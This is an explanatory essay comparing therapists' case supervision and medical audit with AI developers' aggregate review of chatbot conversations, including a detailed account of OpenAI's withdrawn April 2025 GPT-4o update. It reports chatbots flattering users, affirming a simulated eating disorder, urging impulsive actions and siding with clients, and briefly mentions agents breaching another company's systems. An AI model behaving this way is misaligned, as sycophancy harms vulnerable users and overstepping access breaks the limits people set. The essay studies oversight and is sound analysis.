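# Conversation review and expert councils as aggregate supervision of AI models

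## Case supervision of practitioners and aggregate review of AI models

Counsellors, psychotherapists and social workers do most of their work in private, often with one client at a time. Their professions expect them to have case supervision, in which they regularly discuss particular cases with a more experienced colleague who can change how those cases are handled. Clients usually return the following week, so the practitioner and supervisor can often still correct a mistake.

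People now bring the same kinds of problems to AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have used a chatbot for psychological support. The companies that build these models mostly study many past conversations together instead of supervising the models case by case. They look for patterns in how the model responded, then change the model so that it behaves differently in later conversations, mostly with other people. This can be called aggregate review. Medicine has long used a similar method, audit and feedback, which measures clinicians' past practice against a standard and reports the result to them.

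### A supervisor's six tasks

The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Supervision competence framework* (2021) defines supervision as a "formal but collaborative process" of regular consultative support, in which two or more people work together to give clients a safe, ethical and competent service. In Britain, the duty to have supervision lasts for a whole career. The American Psychological Association's *Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (2025) are narrower and cover students in training; one of their six domains is problems of professional competence. For American social workers, the *Best Practice Standards in Social Work Supervision*, from the National Association of Social Workers and the Association of Social Work Boards, put protecting clients first, while also aiming to support practitioners and maintain professional standards.

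In an invented example of case supervision, a counsellor has been seeing a man whose marriage ended in the spring. For two months he has slept badly and talked about having nothing ahead of him. This week he arrived calm, almost cheerful, and mentioned that he had given his dog to his sister. The counsellor took it for his first good week, but something about the session bothers her and she brings it to supervision. Her supervisor asks what changed between last week and this one, and the counsellor realises she does not know. When a man who has long been in despair suddenly becomes calm and gives away something he loves, it can mean he has decided to end his life. They agree that she will phone him that afternoon, ask him directly about suicide, and involve his doctor if the answer worries her. A week later the supervisor follows up with her to ask how he is.

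The supervisor has six tasks in this story, although the last of them stays in the background:

- Noticing what the practitioner missed. The counsellor had all the facts and read them as recovery.
- Correcting this case in time. The phone call happens that afternoon, while it can still help him.
- Following the person. The supervisor asks about the man again, and would wonder if the counsellor stopped mentioning him.
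- Teaching a general lesson. When another client suddenly brightens, the counsellor will ask what has changed.
- Supporting the practitioner. The near miss has shaken her, and the supervisor makes time for that too.
- Having authority to stop bad practice. If she refused to phone, or kept missing such signs in client after client, the supervisor could take the matter to her employer or professional body.

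BACP describes much the same mixture: a supervisor may be mentor, supporter, monitor and ethical gatekeeper in a single session.

Supervision is slow and incomplete. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026) says that where supervisors review cases in weekly meetings, an urgent disclosure may wait 72 hours before a senior clinician looks at it. It adds that training programmes often have more than twelve trainees for each supervisor. The paper promotes an automated supervisor, which is a reason to stress the delay, but weekly meetings would cause some delay in any case. The supervisor also depends on what the counsellor brings and how she remembers it. If the session had not bothered her, nobody else would have heard about the dog. A developer with a stored transcript has an advantage in this respect.

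### The cycle of aggregate review

Aggregate review is a loop in which a company collects conversations, samples or clusters them, judges the responses, revises the model, and measures again. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes nearly the same loop, except that the company first defines the harm and has outside mental health experts check the definitions before it changes the model.

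Aggregate review draws on production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released model, but developers do not study all of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team removed identifying details automatically and excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. The figures therefore omit conversations that users held in temporary chats because the subject was painful.

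The remaining conversations are still far too many to read. A team can draw a random sample or use software to pick out conversations that look suspicious. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened during the exchange. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The software then grouped the problems by common theme. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also has tools that summarise and group conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading individual chats. One user in Sheahan's set had asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, received code that deleted entire rows, ran it, and then reported that the data was gone. The complaint made the error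 visible, which is useful to the developer, but the user had already lost the data.

Reviewers must decide what a good response looks like before they can judge one. For sensitive subjects, OpenAI records this decision in a behaviour taxonomy, which classifies conversations and describes desired and undesired responses to each kind. Outside experts contribute mainly at this stage. Clinicians comment on the definitions, write ideal responses and rate the model's actual responses. Some developers also have a standing council of specialists, whose role is only advisory. Automated classifiers, usually language models with written instructions, then apply the definitions to more conversations than any group of clinicians could read. People also check the classifiers' judgements. Sheahan compared AI judges' severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, with human experts' labels and found that more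 capable judges came closer to the experts.

Developers revise a model mainly through post-training, which teaches a model already trained on a large body of text how to respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the developer first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A lesson from one person's distressing conversation can in this way reach everyone who talks to the new version, though it reaches that person only if he comes back.

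To measure again, a developer can run an offline evaluation, which tests the model on prepared conversations outside live use, or count failures in production after release. OpenAI deliberately fills some of its offline evaluations with hard cases, so their error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains a newer, intermediate method for general readers. The developer takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts the failures. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and some were much worse. For replies that encourage emotional reliance (harmful dependency on the model, or an exclusive attachment to it), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast 10.6 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, a little below its predecessor's 12.6. They learned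 that the actual rate was 32.1 only by measuring again after release.

Scult and colleagues describe in unusual detail one such loop at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists and offers the patients an AI coach between sessions. The coach had held 352,649 conversations. An automated evaluator scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They start with safety events, give extra weight to low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and include a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison. They read only a selection because, as Scult and colleagues argue from research on vigilance, even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

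The clinicians' reading led to product changes that the scores alone might not have. They found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis lines unnecessarily, and the company adjusted the system's thresholds. They also found the coach siding with clients in quarrels with friends and family, a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This happened partly because the coach could see so much of the earlier conversation that it gradually adopted the client's version of events. The company shortened the history the coach could see, and the sycophancy scores improved without new training.

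Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. This supports using the evaluator to direct attention, but the ratio is given without the underlying rates and doesn't show how many poor conversations went unflagged. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two have ties to it.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a model fails badly in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations then has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one failure, because the chance that all 1,000 are free of failures is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. In general, if the failure rate is p, a random sample of n conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one failure.

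If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a team that reads 1,000 conversations and finds no failures has learned little about the failure rate. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of that size is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the true one. At the true rate, ten million conversations would contain about 1,000 failures.

Rates in real traffic can be even lower. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies, as counted by automated graders. The other figures in this table are calculated with the formula.

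| Failure | Rate per 100,000 | Chance of at least one in a random 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 27% | about 9,300 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 5.1% | about 58,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 3.6% | about 81,000 |

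One sighting is seldom enough to recognise a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that their automated audit would catch any failure that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds of failure, they could look for problems as rare as roughly 1 in 35,000. This limit depends heavily on the assumption about the audit, and their only direct evidence for it was a single, fairly common misbehaviour. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would have a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

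Tests before release have the same problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a released model receives far more queries than any test set contains, often by orders of magnitude, so a test can miss failures even when its questions perfectly resemble real use. They measure how likely the model is to give the bad answer to each test query, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities to estimate the highest that a much larger number of queries would produce.

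Classifiers avoid some of this problem by searching all the traffic, but they also raise false alarms. In a million conversations with 100 failures, a classifier that catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations would flag 99 failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be real. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Reading the flagged conversations is still a far better use of a clinician's time than reading 10,000 random ones, which would contain one failure on average. But a classifier searches for what its instructions describe, so reviewers still need the random sample to check for failures the instructions leave out.

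In case supervision, the counsellor chooses which cases to discuss. She was worried about the man who gave away his dog, so she raised his case, and its review didn't depend on a sampling rate. A chatbot has no weekly meeting where it could raise his case.

Some safeguards act while a conversation is still open. At Grow Therapy, a second model checks each message. If there are signs of serious danger, the system pauses the coach, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can carry short notes about signs of danger from one conversation into another for a limited time. These notes are for acute risks, currently self-harm and harm to others. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) object in *Alignment Plausibility* that monitoring in general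 focuses on such emergencies, whereas dependency may develop or a false belief become entrenched over months without a single reply that anyone would flag. They want oversight of AI models to work more like clinical supervision, on a regular schedule, with clear accountability and attention to how a person changes over time.

Whether it can work that way depends on which of the supervisor's six tasks a developer can perform after the fact, across a whole population of conversations, and which need somebody who knows the case while it is still open.

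## Audit and feedback in medicine

Early in the twentieth century, the American surgeon Ernest Codman argued that every hospital should follow every patient it treated for long enough to learn how the treatment turned out. He published his own results, sorting complications under headings such as "Errors Due to Lack of Judgment". *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) traces clinical audit back through Codman to Florence Nightingale's records of soldiers' deaths in the Crimean War. Health services in many countries now audit their clinicians routinely, and researchers have tested audit and feedback in hundreds of randomised trials. No comparable trials exist for aggregate review of AI models, so the medical trials are the best available guide to how much practitioners improve when someone else reviews many of their past cases together.

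### How an audit works

An audit starts from a standard, an explicit statement of what clinicians should do that somebody can check in a record. Suppose a general practice decides that older patients who take anti-inflammatory painkillers for months should also get a drug that protects the stomach, because the painkillers can cause bleeding. Staff draw 200 records of such patients at random and find the protective drug in 140 of them, so compliance is 70%. Each doctor then receives a report with their own compliance rate, perhaps next to the rate for the best-performing practices in the area, and a suggestion about what to change. Six months later, staff measure compliance again in a new sample.

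If the new figure is 76%, the doctors may have improved, or the second sample may have been better by chance. With two samples of 200, the margin of error on the change is about 9 percentage points either way. A single practice usually can't tell a modest gain from chance, which is one reason researchers need trials with many practices.

The example also depends on the fault being common. When 30% of patients are missing a drug, 200 records are more than enough to reveal the problem, but a sample that small would very probably contain none of the rare failures that OpenAI counted in GPT-5.4.

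Ivers and Foy separate audit from advice about a particular patient, such as a colleague's message or a software prompt during an appointment. An audit describes a clinician's pattern of practice over time, and they think clinicians reflect on it best when no patient is in front of them. The distinction is less clear when an audit also identifies individual patients. In a West Yorkshire trial that randomly assigned 144 general practices to different packages of support, the packages included computer searches that picked out the relevant patients for review. Staff in the invented practice could likewise call in the 60 patients without the protective drug. A developer that strips identifying details from conversations before studying them protects its users' privacy but gives up the chance to contact the people whose conversations revealed the problem.

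### What the trials found

The main summary of the evidence is *Audit and feedback*, which Noah Ivers and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The latest update (2026) covers 292 randomised trials, none later than June 2020. Four in five of the trials tested feedback to doctors, most often about prescribing or ordering tests.

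In 177 of the trials, researchers compared how often clinicians with and without audit and feedback did what the standard required. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of them the clinicians who had feedback did no better than the comparison group. When the reviewers pooled the trials and gave more weight to the larger ones, they got an average gain of 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2. The average is probably higher than the median because a minority of trials had large gains. In the invented practice, a gain of 6.2 points would mean that about 12 more of the 200 patients received the drug.

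Even this modest figure may slightly overstate the effect of feedback. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and most trials combined feedback with something else, usually education or reminders. For example, an antibiotic programme in 25 rural Chinese hospitals combined monthly reviews of prescribing with training for doctors and education for parents. Each month the hospitals identified the 10% of doctors who prescribed the most antibiotics and asked them to explain why they had departed from the guidelines. In six months, the antibiotic prescribing rate for children with upper respiratory infections fell from 82% to 40%, while in the comparison hospitals it fell from 75% to 70%. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, the researchers attributed a fall of 29 percentage points to the programme, but nobody can say how much of that came from the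 monthly reviews.

In West Yorkshire, quarterly reports and other support cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The same package had no effect on harder targets such as diabetes control, which also require patients to change their behavior. Ivers and Foy conclude that feedback works best on actions within the clinician's control.

Cochrane also looked for features that went with larger effects. Clinicians improved more when:

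- they started from a low level of performance
- the figures described their own work instead of their team's
- the report compared them with top performers or a benchmark (a comparison with the average made no clear difference)
- a respected local colleague whom they already knew was involved
- they could discuss the results and had help in responding to them
- the feedback came with a plan of action.

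These are mostly comparisons between trials that also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the trials themselves. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Researchers may have repeated the feedback where the problem was hard to fix, or clinicians may have stopped reading it.

Much of the list resembles case supervision. A colleague the doctor knows sits down with her, discusses her own work and agrees with her on what she will do next. An audit seems to have more effect when it includes some of this relationship as well as the statistics.

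Much of the effort in audit and feedback goes into persuading clinicians. Ivers and Foy describe three common reactions to a poor result. Clinicians object that their patients are different, doubt the figures, or say they can't see how to improve. The objections are sometimes right, since routine records often miss what made a patient unusual. Feedback can also distort practice. Endoscopists in one study gamed their figures to appear to meet their targets, and clinicians may neglect care that nobody measures.

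### Progress feedback on a single client

Psychotherapists get a different kind of feedback, about one client who is still in treatment. The client fills in a short questionnaire about symptoms, usually before every session. In the more advanced systems, software compares the scores with the recovery predicted from earlier patients' data. If the client is doing much worse than predicted, the software alerts the therapist that the client is "not on track". Some systems add clinical support tools, such as further questions about the client's motivation or relationship with the therapist, and suggestions for responding to the answers.

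Therapists need help predicting which patients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians had to say which of their 550 patients would probably get worse. They named 3, but 40 got worse. A supervisor who hears only about the cases that worry the therapist would have heard about very few of those 40.

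*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials of such systems for common mental health disorders. Across 30 studies with 13,807 people, clients whose treatment included feedback did better by d = 0.14, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. This means the average client with feedback did better than about 56% of clients without it, where 50% would mean no effect. For clients who were not on track, the effect in 13 studies was about twice as large (d = 0.29), so the average client with feedback did better than about 61% of those without it. If the alerts cause the improvement, the effect should be larger for these clients, because a therapist has little to correct when a client is recovering well.

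A broader analysis makes the advantage for struggling clients look less certain. de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, covered 58 studies with 21,699 patients, including non-randomised studies. They found almost the same overall effect, 0.15, but only 0.17 for clients not on track. For these clients, the effect depended greatly on what the therapist received. It was 0.04 with raw scores alone, 0.12 with scores compared against an expected recovery, and 0.36 with clinical support tools. Fewer patients dropped out with feedback (20.9% against 24.5%). Slightly fewer deteriorated (4.6% against 5.4%), but the difference in deterioration could be due to chance.

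An alert seems to help most when the therapist also gets advice on how to respond. According to *Why are some cases not on track* (2026), researchers still know little about why some clients fail to improve as expected and what would help them.

The averages may overstate the effect of feedback because many studies measured the outcome with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback, which may encourage clients and therapists to attend to the score. In the 2021 analysis, the effect was only 0.08 in studies with an independent measure, against 0.19 in the rest. The averages may also understate how much feedback helps when therapists use it, since many therapists in these trials hardly did. In one Dutch trial, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and it helped only their clients.

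These figures don't show whether feedback on one client is weaker or stronger than an audit, because audit trials mostly count what clinicians did, while trials of progress feedback measure how clients felt. A patient may not get better even when the doctor prescribes exactly what the standard requires.

The difference in timing is easier to judge. An audit of last year's therapy might reveal that many clients had deteriorated without anyone noticing, and next year's clients would benefit. Progress feedback can help a client who is deteriorating now, because the software compares that client's progress with the recovery expected from earlier patients' records. Review of a whole population can therefore inform an open case, if someone is still following the client and can act.

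### One update for every conversation

Each clinician has to read a report, believe it and change a habit. An AI developer can skip the persuasion, because once it releases a retrained model, the change applies to every conversation with that version. On this argument, findings made after the fact could improve a model's behavior more than they have improved clinicians' behavior.

A small formula separates the parts of the argument. If there are N conversations, a share p of them go badly, the correction reaches a share r of practitioners, and it prevents a share e of the failures among those it reaches, then

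failures avoided = N × p × r × e.

For a single retrained model, r is 1. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each have 1,000 relevant conversations a year, a model has the same million conversations, and both handle 30% of them badly. An average audit, with its gain of 6.2 percentage points, would prevent 62,000 failures among the clinicians. If half of them acted on the feedback, as in the Dutch trial, that half must have eliminated about 41% of their failures. Now suppose retraining works just as well on the model as the feedback did on the clinicians who used it.

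| | 1,000 clinicians | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures before the correction | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Share the correction reaches | 50% | 100% |
| Share of failures it prevents there | 41% | 41% |
| Failures avoided | 62,000 | 124,000 |

The model's gain is twice as large only because the correction applies to the whole model. Retraining would match the audit if it prevented only 21% of the model's failures. All the numbers except the 6.2 points and the half are invented, and no trial has compared the two methods. But retraining does have the advantage in reach, and that advantage grows when clinicians are slow to respond or leave and have to be replaced.

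Pooling the conversations also makes rare failures easier to detect. A clinician who makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 conversations would make it about once in ten years, and neither she nor her supervisor would see a pattern. A model with the same failure rate would make the mistake about 100 times in a million conversations, which is often enough for a developer to recognise the pattern if the search is good.

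However, all copies of the model share whatever error remains. Therapists differ in skill, and *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, which pooled six trials with 131 therapists, suggests that feedback helps the weaker ones catch up. Differences between therapists also protect clients, because if one therapist misunderstands a client, the next may not. A person who starts a new chat with the same model will probably be misunderstood in the same way.

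The risk is clearest when the correction itself is faulty. Suppose each of the 1,000 clinicians has an independent 2% chance of misunderstanding a new guideline and therefore mishandling every relevant conversation. About 20 of them will do so, almost never more than 40, and roughly 20,000 of the million conversations will suffer. If retraining has the same 2% chance of teaching a model the wrong lesson, the expected damage is also 20,000 conversations, but there is a 98% chance of no damage and a 2% chance that all one million go wrong.

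Clinicians' reluctance to follow feedback gives some protection against a bad standard. A doctor who objects that her patients are different may be making an excuse, or she may have noticed that the standard is wrong for them. Ivers and Foy give the example of an audit that urges doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. It could harm people with sickle cell disease, whose pain doctors already tend to undertreat, unless the feedback makes allowance for them. Some doctors would ignore the advice for such patients. A model trained towards a bad standard has no cases of its own to check the standard against, so the people who write and check the standard have to raise the objection. If the developer notices the fault, it can withdraw the update from everyone at once, which a health service cannot do.

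Retraining can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A doctor who learns to add a stomach drug will probably go on treating asthma as before. But a model's behaviours all depend on the same set of learned numbers, so training that makes it firmer with one kind of user may make it colder towards another. Side effects matter most when the original failure is rare. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, a million replies would include 321 that encourage emotional reliance, and an update that halved the rate would prevent about 160. If the same update spoiled one in every 1,000 of the other replies, perhaps by sending people to a crisis line when they only wanted to talk about a bad day, it would create about 1,000 new failures. The two kinds of failure are not equally serious, but the update would cause more failures than it prevented if it spoiled more than about one good reply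 in 6,200. Reviewers would need a random sample of nearly 19,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a side effect that rare.

In health research, "balance measures" are checks on care that an audit was not meant to change. Ivers and Foy report that audits rarely include them. An AI developer needs such checks more than a hospital does, because the side effects of correcting a model reach everyone the correction reaches. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update that had affected users everywhere at once.

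## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

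The fault was sycophancy, and it could reach ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI gave in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on 29 April. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a much longer one, which Willison compared to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. Nearly everything known about the causes comes from these two documents. OpenAI chose what to disclose, but much of what it disclosed is embarrassing and therefore easier to believe.

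### What users saw

Some of the sycophancy was flattery. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant and visionary, and quoted it telling someone "You are divine and chosen". According to OpenAI's longer account, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

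*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a worse example from Bloomberg. A user testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's suggestions included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same answer and been pleased with it.

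People pass on such examples because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way. OpenAI did not publish how often it happened or estimate how many people were harmed. Neither account mentions any attempt to find people who had acted on a bad reply. Restoring the old version improved ChatGPT's later answers, but anyone who had already quit a job or stopped eating because of an earlier one needed someone to contact them.

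### User ratings as a training signal

OpenAI usually develops and tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In reinforcement learning, adding a signal reduces the influence of the existing ones. Suppose a man asks about putting his savings into a doubtful business, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on the signal based on user ratings. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which reply training makes more likely depends on how much weight the user ratings have.

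| Weight given to user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

With these invented numbers, the preference flips once the ratings have more than a third of the weight. Suppose two teams each make a change that moves 20% of the weight towards signals favouring agreeable replies. The frank reply still wins when each team tests its own change, but the flattering reply wins when the company combines the changes, so neither team could have found the problem with its own test.

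OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. The company described this as an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

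User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user gives it before finding out whether the advice was good. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and lose his savings a year later. OpenAI concedes roughly this point in the shorter account, saying that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

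Dropping the ratings would not have eliminated sycophancy. Grow Therapy's coach began siding with its clients partly because it had access to so much of their version of events, and Anthropic later measured sycophancy in Claude's responses to people seeking personal guidance.

### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general usefulness, chat performance and personality, and the new model's results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy.

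The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A person who wants praise for a bad decision is not malicious and may never mention suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

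OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

In the remaining and least formal check, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

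OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had reacted favourably, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would have scored well because of the flattery. Many trials of progress feedback in psychotherapy share this weakness. For an independent measure, OpenAI could have had a clinician read a few hundred conversations, or asked users a month later how the advice had turned out.

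An average can also hide serious failures. Suppose 100,000 people each rate a reply, and approval rises from 70% to 72%. If 100 of them received dangerous encouragement and all 100 objected, this would lower the approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. In practice, many of the 100 would have approved because they had asked for the encouragement.

The testers had noticed something that did not show up in the numbers, but they could not say exactly what it was. The counsellor in the invented example of case supervision was in a similar position when her client arrived unusually cheerful, and her supervisor treated her unease as a reason to ask more questions. OpenAI could have done the same by asking the testers for the replies that had bothered them and trying similar prompts on a larger scale.

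Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does compared with a faulty release. If a faulty release does 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and a week's investigation would find the fault, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5%. Under those assumptions, testers' unease could justify waiting a week even if a fault were unlikely.

The absence of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse because OpenAI knew about the risk. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's attitude or manner, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It also said it had only recently recognised how many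 people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its release process was strictest about severe risks such as biological weapons and much looser about personality, although personality may matter more to someone asking whether to leave a marriage.

### What OpenAI promised to change

The first account promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let more users test models before release, and to offer a choice of default personalities. The second set out changes to the release process itself. OpenAI said that it would:

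- treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before its release
- give more weight to staff's hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the release process
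- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

By late 2026 there was some evidence that OpenAI would stop a launch over a model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. This only partly fits the first promise. Astra failed formal tests, whereas the 2025 update passed its tests but felt wrong to some of the people who tried it, so the Astra case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now hold back a model because of testers' impressions.

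OpenAI's evaluations have also become broader. For example, forecasts by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI counted replies that encouraged emotional reliance, which in April 2025 was a research topic but not part of the release process. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 was much too low, however, so even a test for the right problem can underestimate it. OpenAI also revised ChatGPT with the help of mental health clinicians later in 2025.

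Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes fuller release notes, but they are much less likely to learn how it weighs a tester's doubts against good A/B test results, because a launch that staff quietly postpone for a week leaves no public record.

### Robinson's criticism of learning from deployment

Under its general approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a model, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards. In March 2025, about seven weeks before the faulty update, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had objected to the company's account of this approach. Brundage thought the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The April decision to release the update fits his description fairly well, since the evidence against the update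 was real but far from incontrovertible.

David Robinson made a broader criticism when he left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this passage and his warning that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's own agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

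The word "guarantees" is close to right when a company releases models often. If each launch has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such fault in 12 launches is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If better checks halved the risk per launch, the chance would still be about 46%. Robinson accepts that people will make mistakes, and he wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not become a disaster.

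More careful preparation could plausibly have caught the sycophancy before the update was released. Users noticed it within days, some testers had partly noticed it beforehand, and OpenAI already had a written rule against it. The update is therefore a poor example for defenders of iterative deployment, who can argue that some faults show up only in real use. OpenAI makes this argument about subtle changes in tone and style. Rare failures also support it, because they may not appear until a model has been used many times.

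A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion. More time would have helped only if staff had spent it reading conversations or measuring something other than approval. Nuclear engineers can set temperature and pressure limits in advance, but Robinson himself calls the AI industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse". Copying a nuclear plant's caution would therefore also require better measures.

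OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Bot Mutiny also quotes him as saying that OpenAI is expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. The shelving of Astra supports his claim that the company holds models back. Robinson doubts that the company can change enough from within. He wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, and that stronger incentives for safety need to come from outside.

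## Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people ask for personal guidance

A year after the faulty ChatGPT update, Anthropic measured how often Claude told people what they wanted to hear when they asked for advice about a marriage, a job or a debt. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude did so in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used the finding to write new training material, and its next models did better on a test made from past failures.

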